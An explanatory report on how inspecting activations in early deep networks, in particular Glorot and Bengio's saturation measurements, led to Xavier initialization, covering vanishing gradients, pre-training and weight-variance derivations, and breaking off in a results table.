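# How inspecting network activations helped fix training in early deep learning

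## Background: why deep networks were hard to train before 2010

Deep learning is the training of neural networks that have several layers of simple computing units between input and output. Researchers seldom got such networks to train well before about 2006, but they found several remedies over the following decade. Two well-known remedies came from examining the inside of a network. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) tracked the signals in each layer during training and derived a new rule for setting the initial weights. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made pictures of the image patterns that activate particular parts of a network, and changed its early layers after seeing them.

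### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through successive layers of units. In the standard form that Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, set out, unit j computes

h_j = F(b_j + Σ_i w_ij x_i)

The inputs x_i are the outputs of the layer below. Each weight w_ij sets how strongly input x_i affects unit j, and the bias b_j shifts the total up or down. The result, h_j, is the unit's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and in 2010 a network with five of them was considered deep.

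F is the activation function, and it has to be something other than a straight line. If every layer only added up weighted inputs, a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum, and depth would gain nothing. Three activation functions matter in this history:

| Function | Formula | Range of the output h | Slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^−x) | 0 to 1 | h(1 − h) | 0.25, at x = 0 |
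| Hyperbolic tangent (tanh) | (e^x − e^−x)/(e^x + e^−x) | −1 to 1 | 1 − h² | 1, at x = 0 |
| Rectified linear unit (ReLU) | max(0, x) | 0 upwards | 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x | 1 |

The sigmoid and tanh activation functions flatten out at both ends. A unit is saturated when its output lies on one of these flat parts, where even a large change in input hardly changes the output. For example, a sigmoid unit with an activation of 0.99 has a slope of about 0.01, which is about 25 times smaller than the maximum. Most networks of the 1990s and 2000s used one of these functions, and the ReLU became the usual choice only after 2010.

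### How training works, and how a gradient shrinks

Training begins with initialization, which usually sets the weights to small random numbers. The network then processes examples with known correct labels, and a formula turns its mistakes into a single number, the training error. For classification, a common formula is −log P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The error is about 0.1 when P is 0.9 and about 4.6 when P is 0.01.

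Gradient descent reduces this error in small steps. Each step uses the derivative of the error with respect to every weight and bias, which measures how much the error would change if that value moved slightly. All the values are then updated at once by the rule θ ← θ − εg, where θ stands for the weights and biases, g for the derivatives and ε for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Glorot and Bengio averaged g over ten examples before each step.

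Back-propagation is the procedure that computes the derivatives. It starts at the output, where the effect of each signal on the error is easy to work out, and moves towards the input one layer at a time by the chain rule of calculus. The simplest case is a network with a single unit in each of five hidden layers. Write s_k for the total input to unit k, and s_6 for the input to the output unit. One backward step is then

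∂E/∂s_k = F′(s_k) · w_(k+1) · ∂E/∂s_(k+1)

where E is the error and F′ is the slope of the activation function. Five such steps carry the gradient from the output to the first hidden layer:

∂E/∂s_1 = [F′(s_1) w_2] · [F′(s_2) w_3] · … · [F′(s_5) w_6] · ∂E/∂s_6

With sigmoid units, no slope in this product exceeds 0.25, so the five slopes multiply to at most 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. Unless the weights are large enough to compensate, the first layer changes about a thousand times more slowly than the last. This is a serious problem because every later layer depends on the first layer's output, which for a long time is little more than a random scrambling of the image.

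### The origin of the vanishing-gradient problem

Hochreiter (1991) gave the first detailed account of this effect in a German diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*. He wanted to know why recurrent networks took so long to learn. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its activations back into itself, so earlier items can affect later outputs. Unfolding it in time gives a layered network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. An error that depends on an input ten steps back must therefore travel through ten layers. Hochreiter noted that the analysis also covers networks with many layers and no feedback.

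He found that the product of slopes and weights shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps, which makes it very hard to keep near 1. He based his estimate partly on his experiments, where the activations of sigmoid units mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8, a range over which the average slope is 0.22. His initial weights had an average size of 0.1, so each backward step along one path through the network multiplies the error by about 0.022, and five steps reduce it to roughly five billionths of its original size. The error shrinks more slowly in a real network because a wide layer offers many paths whose contributions add up, though contributions of opposite sign partly cancel.

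Hochreiter also named the starting weights as a cause. Experimenters set them near zero to avoid extreme values that training would later have to undo, but this made the product very small and learning slow. He described this link between initialization and vanishing gradients nineteen years before Glorot and Bengio published their rule. However, he pursued different remedies, shortening the input sequences and designing units through which the error could flow without shrinking.

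Hochreiter later explained in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* why neither larger weights nor a higher learning rate solves the problem. With sigmoid units, a weight must be at least 4 for a single factor in the gradient product to reach 1, but large weights also push units into saturation, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate enlarges every update by the same proportion, so the first layer still lags as far behind the last. In practice, training failed even over short delays. On a task that required the network to recall the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last, one standard gradient method, at its best setting, succeeded in 78% of runs with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten.

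Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, set three requirements for a recurrent network that stores one bit of information: it must hold the bit for any length of time, noise in the input must not erase the bit, and training must be able to produce the network in reasonable time. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, a network that meets the first two requirements has derivatives that shrink exponentially with the time elapsed, so gradient descent can hardly find it. They also tested the simplest case, a single tanh unit with feedback, on sequences of twenty steps. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the initial weight was small, and it succeeded even less often on longer sequences.

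This result is in one way stronger than Hochreiter's, because it holds for any choice of weights. It is also narrower, because it applies only when the network must protect a stored bit against noise indefinitely. A five-layer image classifier doesn't have to do that. It has the same product of slopes and weights, but its weights can be set to keep the product close to 1. Later researchers have mostly cited the 1994 paper for the problem. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, credit it with detailing both the vanishing gradient and its opposite, the exploding gradient. Glorot and Bengio also cite it when they note that gradients in deep layered networks may vanish or explode.

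### Unsupervised pre-training as a workaround

By the mid-2000s, researchers knew that deep networks were hard to train. Hinton wrote in a review article, *Learning multiple layers of representation*, that back-propagation needed labelled data and did not work well in deep networks. By 2010, most researchers in the field were getting around this with a method from *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006). The method was to train the layers one at a time, without labels, before training the whole network.

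The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of visible units (the pixels) and one layer of hidden units. In Hadji and Wildes's summary, the training procedure first switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the image and the current weights. It then uses the same connections in reverse to reconstruct the image from the hidden units. Finally, it compares how often each pixel and hidden unit are on together in the original and in the reconstruction, and adjusts the weight between them in proportion to the difference. After many repetitions, the hidden layer captures regularities in the images, and its outputs serve as the input for training the next layer in the same way. Once every layer has been trained, ordinary back-propagation with labelled examples fine-tunes the whole network.

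The first results were good but not dramatic. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues reported that a network with three hidden layers misread 1.25% of 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.5% for the best back-propagation networks not tailored to the task. They fine-tuned their network with a method other than back-propagation. The field was impressed mainly that deep networks could now be trained at all. *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2009) says that training deep architectures was unsuccessful until algorithms based on unsupervised pre-training arrived.

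Researchers were less sure why pre-training helped. According to one analysis cited by Glorot and Bengio, it starts gradient descent in a better region, which leads to solutions that work better on new data. But they also cite an earlier finding that training layer by layer with labels throughout beat the standard method too, which suggests that unlabelled data were not the essential ingredient. Pre-training is, among other things, a computationally intensive way of choosing the starting weights. If much of its benefit came from those weights, a method that needed less computation might do nearly as well, which was a reason to study why networks without pre-training kept failing.

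### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

Deep convolutional networks could be trained tolerably well even before 2006. In slides from August 2006, LeCun (2006) wrote that back-propagation could train deep architectures reasonably well, and that it worked better if they had some structure, as convolutional networks do. In the same slides, he answered "NO!" to the question of whether the general problem was solved. The common statement that nobody could train deep networks before 2006 therefore applies best to fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below.

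A convolutional network replaces most of those connections with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 7 by 7 pixels, that slides across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. This operation is called convolution, and it produces a grid of activations called a feature map, whose values are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, it needs far fewer of them. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 7 by 7 filter has 147 weights, while a single fully connected unit would need 150,528.

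The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. A 224-pixel row yields about 110 positions with a stride of 2 and about half as many with a stride of 4. A larger stride saves computation but samples the image more coarsely. Pooling shrinks the feature map further. The usual form, max pooling, keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so a pattern can shift by a pixel or two with little effect on the layers above.

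Convolutional networks were not widely used before 2012, partly because they needed more labelled images than most researchers had, as Hadji and Wildes observe. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supplied enough. Its 2012 competition provided 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes and ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a model's top five guesses. Zeiler and Fergus report that AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, had a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. This margin led much of computer vision to adopt convolutional networks soon afterwards.

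Zeiler and Fergus attribute the revival of deep networks to larger training sets, fast graphics processors and better protection against overfitting, especially dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. None of these came from studying what a network does internally, which matters when judging how much such study contributed.

### Two ways of looking inside

In this report, inspection means measuring or visualizing any of a network's internal signals or weights, as opposed to its outputs or error rate. In the early 2010s, researchers inspected networks in two ways, which support quite different conclusions.

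To compute signal statistics, a researcher feeds a fixed set of examples through the network, records the activations or back-propagated gradients of every unit in a layer, and calculates their mean, variance or histogram. A sigmoid layer whose activations average 0.02 with little spread is saturated, whatever the images show. Hochreiter's observation that activations stayed between 0.2 and 0.8 was an early measurement of this kind. These statistics don't show which patterns a unit detects, but researchers can use them to test theoretical predictions of how the variance should change from layer to layer.

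Feature visualization produces a picture of what a unit responds to. This is easy in the first layer, where each weight multiplies one pixel and the filter can be printed as a small image. It is harder in higher layers, where the weights multiply the outputs of other layers instead of pixels. One early method started from an image and changed its pixels step by step until a chosen unit became as active as possible. Zeiler and Fergus objected that it depended on a careful choice of starting image and did not show how far a pattern could vary before the unit stopped responding. Pictures can expose faults that an average would hide, but a person has to judge what a good filter looks like because no formula defines it.

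In both of the cases that opened this section, researchers inspected a network, changed it and recorded an improvement. Several explanations fit that sequence. The inspection may have revealed a fault that nobody would otherwise have found. Existing theory may have pointed to the same repair, as Hochreiter's analysis of small starting weights perhaps did. Or researchers might have found the repair soon enough by ordinary trial and error, which Zeiler and Fergus hoped understanding would replace. The question throughout is whether looking inside the networks caused the improvements credited to it.

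## Measuring saturation in sigmoid and tanh networks

Pre-training made deep networks work but did not show why they failed without it. Glorot and Bengio therefore studied deep networks trained from random weights with back-propagation alone. They checked each hidden layer for saturation throughout training.

### The experiment

The networks were fully connected, with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The output layer was a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. All biases started at 0, and each weight started as a random number between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the size of the layer below. This rule was common at the time. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, it gives initial weights between about −0.032 and 0.032.

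Glorot and Bengio compared sigmoid, tanh and softsign activation functions in the hidden layers. The softsign, x/(1 + |x|), had been proposed by Bergstra and colleagues the year before. It has the same range as tanh, −1 to 1, but approaches its limits much more slowly. Glorot and Bengio chose the learning rate separately for each kind of network, based on the network's error on validation images (images kept out of training) after 5 million updates. A poor result for one function is therefore unlikely to come from using a learning rate that suited another.

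They used four sets of images:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapeset-3×2 | Synthetic shapes, 32 × 32 pixels | 9 | Unlimited |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 40,000 |
| Small-ImageNet | Grey photographs, 37 × 37 pixels | 10 | 90,000 |

Glorot and Bengio built Shapeset-3×2 for this kind of study. Each image shows one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses) of random size, position, rotation and shade, and two shapes may partly overlap. The network has to name the shapes present, which can be any of three single shapes or six pairs. Because a program can generate as many images as needed, the network has no fixed training set to memorize, and if it fails to learn, the likely cause is the optimization rather than a shortage of data.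 The saturation plots all come from Shapeset-3×2, though Glorot and Bengio report similar behaviour on the other datasets.

### How to read the plots

Glorot and Bengio ran the same 300 test images through the network at different times during training and recorded the activations. A layer of 1,000 units yields 300,000 numbers each time, so they needed to summarize them.

For the sigmoid, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of each layer's activations over time. A mean near 0 with a small standard deviation indicates saturation at the lower end. A mean near 0.5 is ambiguous because all the activations may be close to 0.5, where the curve is steepest, or half may be at 0 and half at 1. The standard deviation distinguishes these cases, since it is close to 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

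The mean is of little use for measuring saturation in tanh networks, because units saturated at −1 and 1 cancel each other out. Glorot and Bengio instead plotted the 98th percentile, the value below which 98% of activations lie. When it is close to 1, some units have saturated at the upper end. The standard deviation then indicates how many others are saturated, because it can approach 1 only if nearly all activations are near −1 or 1.

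A histogram of activations shows their whole distribution at one point in training. Peaks at the two ends suggest saturation, while a single narrow peak at 0 suggests the opposite problem. Tanh is almost linear near 0, so a layer that stays there does little more than add up weighted inputs. Glorot and Bengio wanted to avoid both problems. However, their histograms pool all units and all images, so they cannot distinguish units that respond differently to different images from units that are each stuck at a different value.

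Researchers still measure saturation layer by layer. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), a physics paper that uses tanh networks, defines a layer's saturation score as one minus the average slope of its units. For tanh, this equals the average squared activation. The score is 0 when the units operate on the straight part of the curve and approaches 1 as they saturate. Changing one of the network's settings changed which of the first two hidden layers had the higher score.

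### Sigmoid networks: the top layer shuts down

One plot shows the activations of a network with four hidden layers of sigmoid units. Almost as soon as training began, the activations of the top hidden layer fell to about 0. The three layers below it had mean activations above 0.5, highest in the third layer and lowest in the first. The saturated top layer slowed learning in the whole network, because gradients have to pass through it to reach the lower layers.

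Around epoch 100, the top layer slowly came out of saturation on its own. (An epoch normally means one pass through the training set, but with unlimited images it can only mean some fixed number of updates.) At the same time, the first hidden layer began to saturate and so to stabilize. Glorot and Bengio had not expected a saturated layer to recover. They think such recoveries explain the plateaus sometimes seen in training, when the error stays level for a long time and then falls again.

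A sigmoid network with five hidden layers never recovered from saturation during training. This agrees with the search for the best depth on Shapeset-3×2, where four layers worked best for the sigmoid and five for the other functions. Even the four-layer sigmoid network reached a poorer solution than the tanh and softsign networks.

### The bias-first hypothesis

Glorot and Bengio's explanation begins at the output layer. If h stands for the activations of the top hidden layer, W for the output weights and b for the output biases, the scores that enter the softmax are

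s = b + Wh

At the start of training, h does little to help predict the label because several layers of random weights have scrambled the image. The output biases don't depend on the image, so gradient descent can quickly set them to match how common each class is. This is the best a network can do while ignoring its input. With ten equally common classes, the network then predicts a probability of 0.1 for each class, which gives an error of about 2.30.

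From then on, Wh raises the average error, because it shifts the scores from image to image in ways unrelated to the label. Training therefore pushes Wh towards 0, and one way to do this is to push h towards 0.

Pushing outputs toward 0 does no damage in tanh and softsign units. Their slope is greatest at 0, so gradients still reach the lower layers, which can go on to learn useful features. A sigmoid unit, however, outputs 0 only when its total input is strongly negative, where its curve is flat. Pushing its output toward 0 therefore removes the useless signal but also blocks the gradients that could make the signal useful. A little gradient still gets through, and in the four-layer network the lower layers slowly learned something that helped with the task. The top layer then left saturation.

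Glorot and Bengio tested this account only indirectly. They report that sigmoid networks with pre-trained weights do not saturate in this way, which fits the idea that the saturation starts with useless features in the lower layers. But pre-trained weights may also differ from random ones in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of useful features. The top layers of tanh and softsign networks also did not saturate in this way, which the hypothesis predicts. Glorot and Bengio proposed the steps in between but did not test them. They report no experiment that removes or freezes the output biases, and they did not measure how well h predicts the label early in training. They also don't explain why training should shrink h when shrinking W would work as well, or why the lower layers should have means above 0.5.

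Later work supports the first step in a slightly different form. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, deep linear networks with bias terms first learn the best constant output. They observed the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose outputs at first matched the average label whatever the image. They also found it in networks without biases, when the inputs had enough in common for the ordinary weights to produce the constant output.

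That last result matters for sigmoid networks because sigmoid activations start near 0.5 for every image and so act much like a bias. One update changes the score of class k through the bias by ε(y_k − P_k), where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The same update changes the score through the weights by that amount times the sum of the squared activations, which is about 250 for 1,000 units at 0.5. By this arithmetic, the output weights learn the class frequencies much faster than the biases do, so "constant answer first" may be a better name for the hypothesis than "biases first". Rubruck and colleagues did not test whether this phase drives sigmoid units into saturation.

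Sansone and De Natale (2017) independently observed the same saturation in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible*. They trained sigmoid networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and tracked the mean and standard deviation of each layer's activations over the first 90,000 updates. With three common ways of setting the starting weights, including the one Glorot and Bengio proposed, the top hidden layer's activations drifted towards 0 and the output hardly varied.

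It did not drift with two other methods, which both control the scale of the weights more closely. One was their own, which chooses weights and biases so that each unit's total input is centred on 0 and spread widely enough to carry the most information. Test error was 1.85% to 1.92% with their method and 2.07% with the other, compared with 2.94% to 3.32% for the three methods that saturated. When they enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the digits, those three still saturated early, but the gap in final error shrank to about 0.1 percentage points, so early saturation evidently did less lasting harm there.

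These results suggest a simpler explanation than Glorot and Bengio's, which is that the top layer is useless at first mainly because it hardly responds to the image. They supposed that it responds to the wrong things. With the sigmoid's small slope and their starting weights, each layer shrinks the differences between images by a factor of about seven, so less than a two-thousandth of the original difference remains after four layers. If the simpler explanation is right, training also has very little useless variation to suppress, and the reason h falls to 0 is less clear than their account suggests.

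### Tanh and softsign networks

In tanh networks, by contrast, the hidden layers saturated one after another, starting with the first. By the end of training, the activation histograms had peaks at −1 and 1 or around 0, with heavy saturation in the lower layers. Glorot and Bengio wrote that the cause "remains to be understood".

Kumar (2017), in *On weight initialization in deep neural networks*, offered an explanation for why the lower layers of tanh networks saturate more. With the starting weights that Glorot and Bengio used, the variance of the signal falls by about two-thirds at each layer, so the total inputs are largest in the first layer and smallest in the last. Larger inputs lie further out on the tanh curve, so the lower layers should be more saturated. Kumar calculated the resulting distributions of activations and found that they resemble Glorot and Bengio's histograms.

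Kumar's calculation gives the correct order of the layers, but it describes the network before its first update, while the histograms show it at the end of training. On Kumar's assumptions, the total input to the first layer has a variance of 1/3 at the start. The output of a tanh unit with normally distributed input has two peaks only if the input variance exceeds 1/2, so even the first layer should begin with a single peak at 0. Training must have enlarged its inputs afterwards. Kumar's argument explains why the first layer starts closer to saturation than the others, but not why the inputs grow or why saturation then spreads upwards one layer at a time.

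In softsign networks, all the layers moved together, quickly at first and then slowly, and they saturated less. At the end of training, many activations were between 0.6 and 0.8 in size, on the bends of the curve between its steep middle and its flat ends. Glorot and Bengio considered this a good range because the function is clearly non-linear there and gradients would still flow well.

The second half of that judgement is generous. The slope of the softsign at activation h is (1 − |h|)², which is only 0.16 at 0.6 and 0.04 at 0.8. A tanh unit has the same slopes at activations of about 0.92 and 0.98, which most readers of a histogram would call saturated. Because the same activation can correspond to very different slopes in the two functions, their histograms are not directly comparable. The softsign's real advantage is that its slope falls off slowly. If the total input to a softsign unit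 at 0.8 and a tanh unit at 0.98 grows by another 1, the softsign's slope drops from 0.04 to about 0.03 and the tanh's from 0.04 to about 0.005. A softsign unit pushed far into saturation can therefore recover more easily.

### The case against the sigmoid

From these measurements, Glorot and Bengio concluded that sigmoids should be avoided in deep networks that start from small random weights, and that functions symmetric around 0 are better. They also recommended monitoring activations and gradients across layers to investigate training problems.

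*Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) had already recommended tanh over the sigmoid because the sigmoid's average output is not 0, a separate problem from saturation in the top layer. As Glorot and Bengio summarize it, the non-zero mean produces large singular values in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. When the error curves much more sharply in one direction than in the others, the learning rate has to be small enough for that direction, which slows progress in the rest.

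In Glorot and Bengio's final comparison, sigmoid networks had the highest test error on all four datasets, though only by a small margin on Small-ImageNet. Error rates alone were enough reason to drop them, but the activations helped explain why they did badly. Glorot and Bengio used the activations to trace the fault to one layer, connect it with the plateaus in the error curve, and show that tanh networks had a different fault, which started at the opposite end of the network. Researchers soon had a further alternative in the ReLU. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot et al. used it to train deep networks to their best performance without pre-training.

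In *Revise Saturated Activation Functions*, Xu, Huang and Li (2016) questioned whether saturation was the right diagnosis, because tanh also saturates yet trains much more reliably. They blamed the sigmoid's behaviour around an input of 0, where its slope is 0.25 and its output is 0.5, compared with 1 and 0 for tanh. To test this, they replaced it with 4 × sigmoid(x) − 2, which matches tanh's slope and output at 0 but still saturates at both ends. In a 33-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training diverged with the ordinary sigmoid. The rescaled version reached a test accuracy of 59.1%, close to the 62.0% of tanh.

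This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rescaled function is exactly 2 tanh(x/2), a stretched tanh. Its success supports Glorot and Bengio's preference for symmetric functions, but rescaling changes the slope and the offset together, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. In a more informative comparison, Xu and colleagues tested a tanh with its negative half multiplied by 0.25 against a "leaky" ReLU, which also multiplies its negative half by 0.25 but does not saturate. The two reached 70.4% and 70.6%, respectively. In that network, at least, saturation did almost no harm, possibly because most total inputs stayed near 0.

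Other researchers kept the sigmoid and changed the starting weights. Kumar calculated that a sigmoid layer needs weights with a standard deviation of about 3.6/√n, roughly six times what Glorot and Bengio had used in these experiments. A ten-layer network trained quickly on CIFAR-10 with these weights, but training appeared to stall with the smaller weights of Xavier initialization.

In 2022, Yilmaz and Poli, in *Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function*, initialized the weights with a nonzero mean. They showed that the average gradient is multiplied at each backward step by roughly the activation's slope times the number of units, n, times the mean weight. With a mean of 0, the average gradient vanishes immediately. A large positive mean saturates the units at 1, but a mean of about −8/n keeps them away from both 0 and 1. They tested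 networks with 10 and 15 hidden layers on six small classification problems, with thirty runs for each setting. Plain back-propagation failed in every run with Xavier initialization and succeeded in nearly all runs with the negative mean. Kumar's initialization also worked in nearly all runs, but typically only after several thousand epochs with little progress.

The largest of these problems had 3,186 examples, so the results don't show that the sigmoid is a good choice for large image classifiers. They do show that sigmoid networks can learn even when they are much deeper than the five-layer network that never recovered. Glorot and Bengio's warning therefore holds for networks that start from small random weights, as they originally stated.

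## Xavier initialization: from signal variance to a rule for weights

Glorot and Bengio's warning leaves open how large the starting weights should be. Researchers had long known that their size mattered. In 1990, Kolen and Pollack, in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, trained networks on simple functions from many random starting points and found that the overall size of the initial weights significantly affected learning.

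Glorot and Bengio derived a formula for the size of the initial weights from the variance of the signals passing through the network. They called it normalized initialization, but most researchers now call it Xavier initialization, after Glorot's first name.

### Deriving the rule

Consider a layer with n_in inputs and n_out units. Just after initialization, unit j receives the total input

s_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i

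and outputs h_j = F(s_j). The derivation rests on four assumptions, most of which *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks* (2023) lists explicitly:

1. The weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, and have mean 0 and the same variance, Var[w].
2. The inputs have mean 0 and the same variance, Var[x].
3. The biases are 0.
4. The total inputs are small enough that the activation function is nearly a straight line with slope 1, so F(s) ≈ s.

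The fourth assumption is known as the linear regime. It suits tanh and softsign, which pass through the origin with a slope of 1, but not the sigmoid.

The forward calculation starts from an identity that Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, gives for two independent random numbers A and B:

Var[AB] = Var[A]Var[B] + Var[A]E[B]² + Var[B]E[A]²

Here E stands for the mean. Weights and inputs both have mean 0, so the last two terms disappear and each product w_ij x_i has variance Var[w]Var[x]. The unit adds up n_in of these products, which gives

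Var[s_j] = n_in Var[w] Var[x]

The variances add up like this only if the terms, each a weight times an input, are uncorrelated. Kumar showed that independent weights with mean 0 make them uncorrelated even when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels in an image are.

In the linear regime, h_j has the same variance as s_j. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by n_in Var[w], and the signal keeps its size from layer to layer only if

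n_in Var[w] = 1

The backward calculation is almost the same. Input i feeds all n_out units, so its gradient adds up a contribution from each of them:

∂E/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ij ∂E/∂s_j

In this formula, E is the training error. If the gradients on the right are also independent of the weights, each backward step multiplies the gradient's variance by n_out Var[w]. That independence is only approximate, because the error depends on every weight in the network. To keep the gradients the same size, the weights must satisfy

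n_out Var[w] = 1

A layer can meet both conditions only if it has as many inputs as units. For other layers, Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

Var[w] = 2/(n_in + n_out)

Xavier initialization sets the variance of the weights to 2/(n_in + n_out). This is the harmonic mean of 1/n_in, which preserves the signal's variance on the forward pass, and 1/n_out, which preserves the gradient's variance on the backward pass. For example, if the first layer of an MNIST network maps 784 pixels to 1,000 units, the weights have a variance of about 0.00112. The signal's variance is then multiplied by 0.88 on the forward pass, and the gradient's by 1.12 on the backward pass.

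Kumar considers the backward condition unnecessary, because gradients flow well enough once the forward signal keeps its variance. The arithmetic largely supports him. If every layer meets the forward condition exactly, its backward factor is n_out/n_in, and the product of these factors over several layers is the last width divided by the first. A network that narrows from 1,000 units to 250 changes the gradient's variance by a factor of four, however many layers lie in between, which is harmless compared with a factor that compounds at every layer.

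The last step turns the variance into a range. A number drawn uniformly between −a and a has variance a²/3. Setting this equal to 2/(n_in + n_out) and solving for a gives

a = √6 / √(n_in + n_out)

The 6 is the 3 from the uniform distribution multiplied by the 2 from the compromise. A normal distribution with the same variance works too, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives it as the typical form.

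### A worked example with 1,000-unit layers

The older rule draws weights uniformly from −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.0316 and the variance is 0.0316²/3, or 1/3,000. This makes n Var[w] = 1/3, so each layer cuts the variance of the signal to a third. Under the new rule, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a limit of √(6/2,000), or 0.0548, and n Var[w] is exactly 1. For layers of equal width, the new rule simply multiplies the initial weights by √3, or about 1.73.

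The difference compounds with depth. The table shows the variances that the linear calculation predicts under the older rule for a network with five hidden layers, assuming the inputs and the gradient at the fifth hidden layer both have variance 1. Under the new rule, every entry would be 1.

| Hidden layer | Activations | Back-propagated gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
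| 2 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.333 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.012 |

After five layers, the variance of the activations has fallen to (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%, of the input's, and their standard deviation to about 6%. The back-propagated gradient shrinks from the top layer to the bottom.

The last column is, surprisingly, the same for every layer. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to x_i · ∂E/∂s_j, the product of the weight's input and the gradient at the unit it feeds. From the lower layers to the upper ones, the inputs shrink and the gradients grow, and the two effects cancel exactly. Glorot and Bengio found that the weight gradients in their tanh networks were roughly the same size in every layer just after initialization. This surprised them at first, but they then found that their own equations predicted it.

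This complicates the usual account of vanishing gradients, in which the first layer learns slowly because little gradient reaches it. In these networks, the weight gradients start out equally small in every layer, at about a ninth of their size under the new rule for the same gradient at the top. A higher learning rate could make up for that, and Glorot and Bengio had already chosen the learning rate separately for each network.

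The harm may therefore come slightly later, once training begins. The weight gradients then came to differ in size between layers and grew larger in the lower ones, especially under the older rule. Glorot and Bengio suggested that gradients of very different sizes slow training, since a learning rate that suits one layer is wrong for another, but they did not test this separately. They also warned that the variance formulas no longer hold during training, because by then the weights have adapted to the activations and the units have left the linear regime.

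### The layer Jacobian

Glorot and Bengio also checked their calculation by measuring each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂h_j/∂x_i. These derivatives give how much each output changes when one input changes slightly. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the Jacobian has a million entries, which in the linear regime are the weights.

The singular values of this large matrix summarize how the layer scales small changes to its input. If the input changes by a small fixed amount in every possible direction, the resulting changes in the output form an ellipsoid. The singular values are the lengths of its half-axes relative to the size of the input change. A singular value of 1 means the layer preserves the size of changes along that axis, while a value of 0.1 means it shrinks them tenfold. The same matrix carries gradients backwards, so its singular values also describe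 how the layer scales gradients. Glorot and Bengio started from the idea that training may be harder when these values are far from 1.

Glorot and Bengio measured an average singular value of about 0.5 with the older rule and 0.8 with the new one. These values are close to those predicted by the theory of large random matrices. For a square matrix of independent weights, the predicted average is about 0.85 × √(n Var[w]), which is 0.49 for the older rule and 0.85 for the new one. The small shortfall with the new rule is expected because the slope of tanh is below 1 everywhere except at 0.

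The ratio of activation variance from one layer to the next is the average of the squared singular values, although Glorot and Bengio described it as the average singular value. The ratio is 1/3 for the older rule and 1 for the new one. Under the older rule, 0.4% of the variance therefore survives five layers, not the 3% that results from using the average singular value of 0.5 as the ratio. The new rule preserves the variance from layer to layer, even though its average singular value is 0.8.

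The new rule also leaves a wide spread around the average. The singular values of a single layer range from almost 0 to about 2, so the layer nearly erases some changes in its input and doubles others. Stacking layers widens this range further. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) therefore distinguishes two goals. Earlier random initializations aimed to keep the mean squared singular value of the whole network near 1. Dynamical isometry is stricter and requires every singular value to be near 1.

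Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, can meet the stricter requirement if they start from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The number of training epochs they need then does not grow with depth. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) also showed that unsupervised pre-training can find favourable starting weights for such networks if the task has the right structure. This supports the suspicion that pre-training worked partly by choosing better starting weights.

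### The effect on test error

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with five hidden layers under both rules, and reported these test errors in per cent:

| Activation function and rule | Shapeset-3×2 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, older rule | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, Xavier | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign, older rule | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
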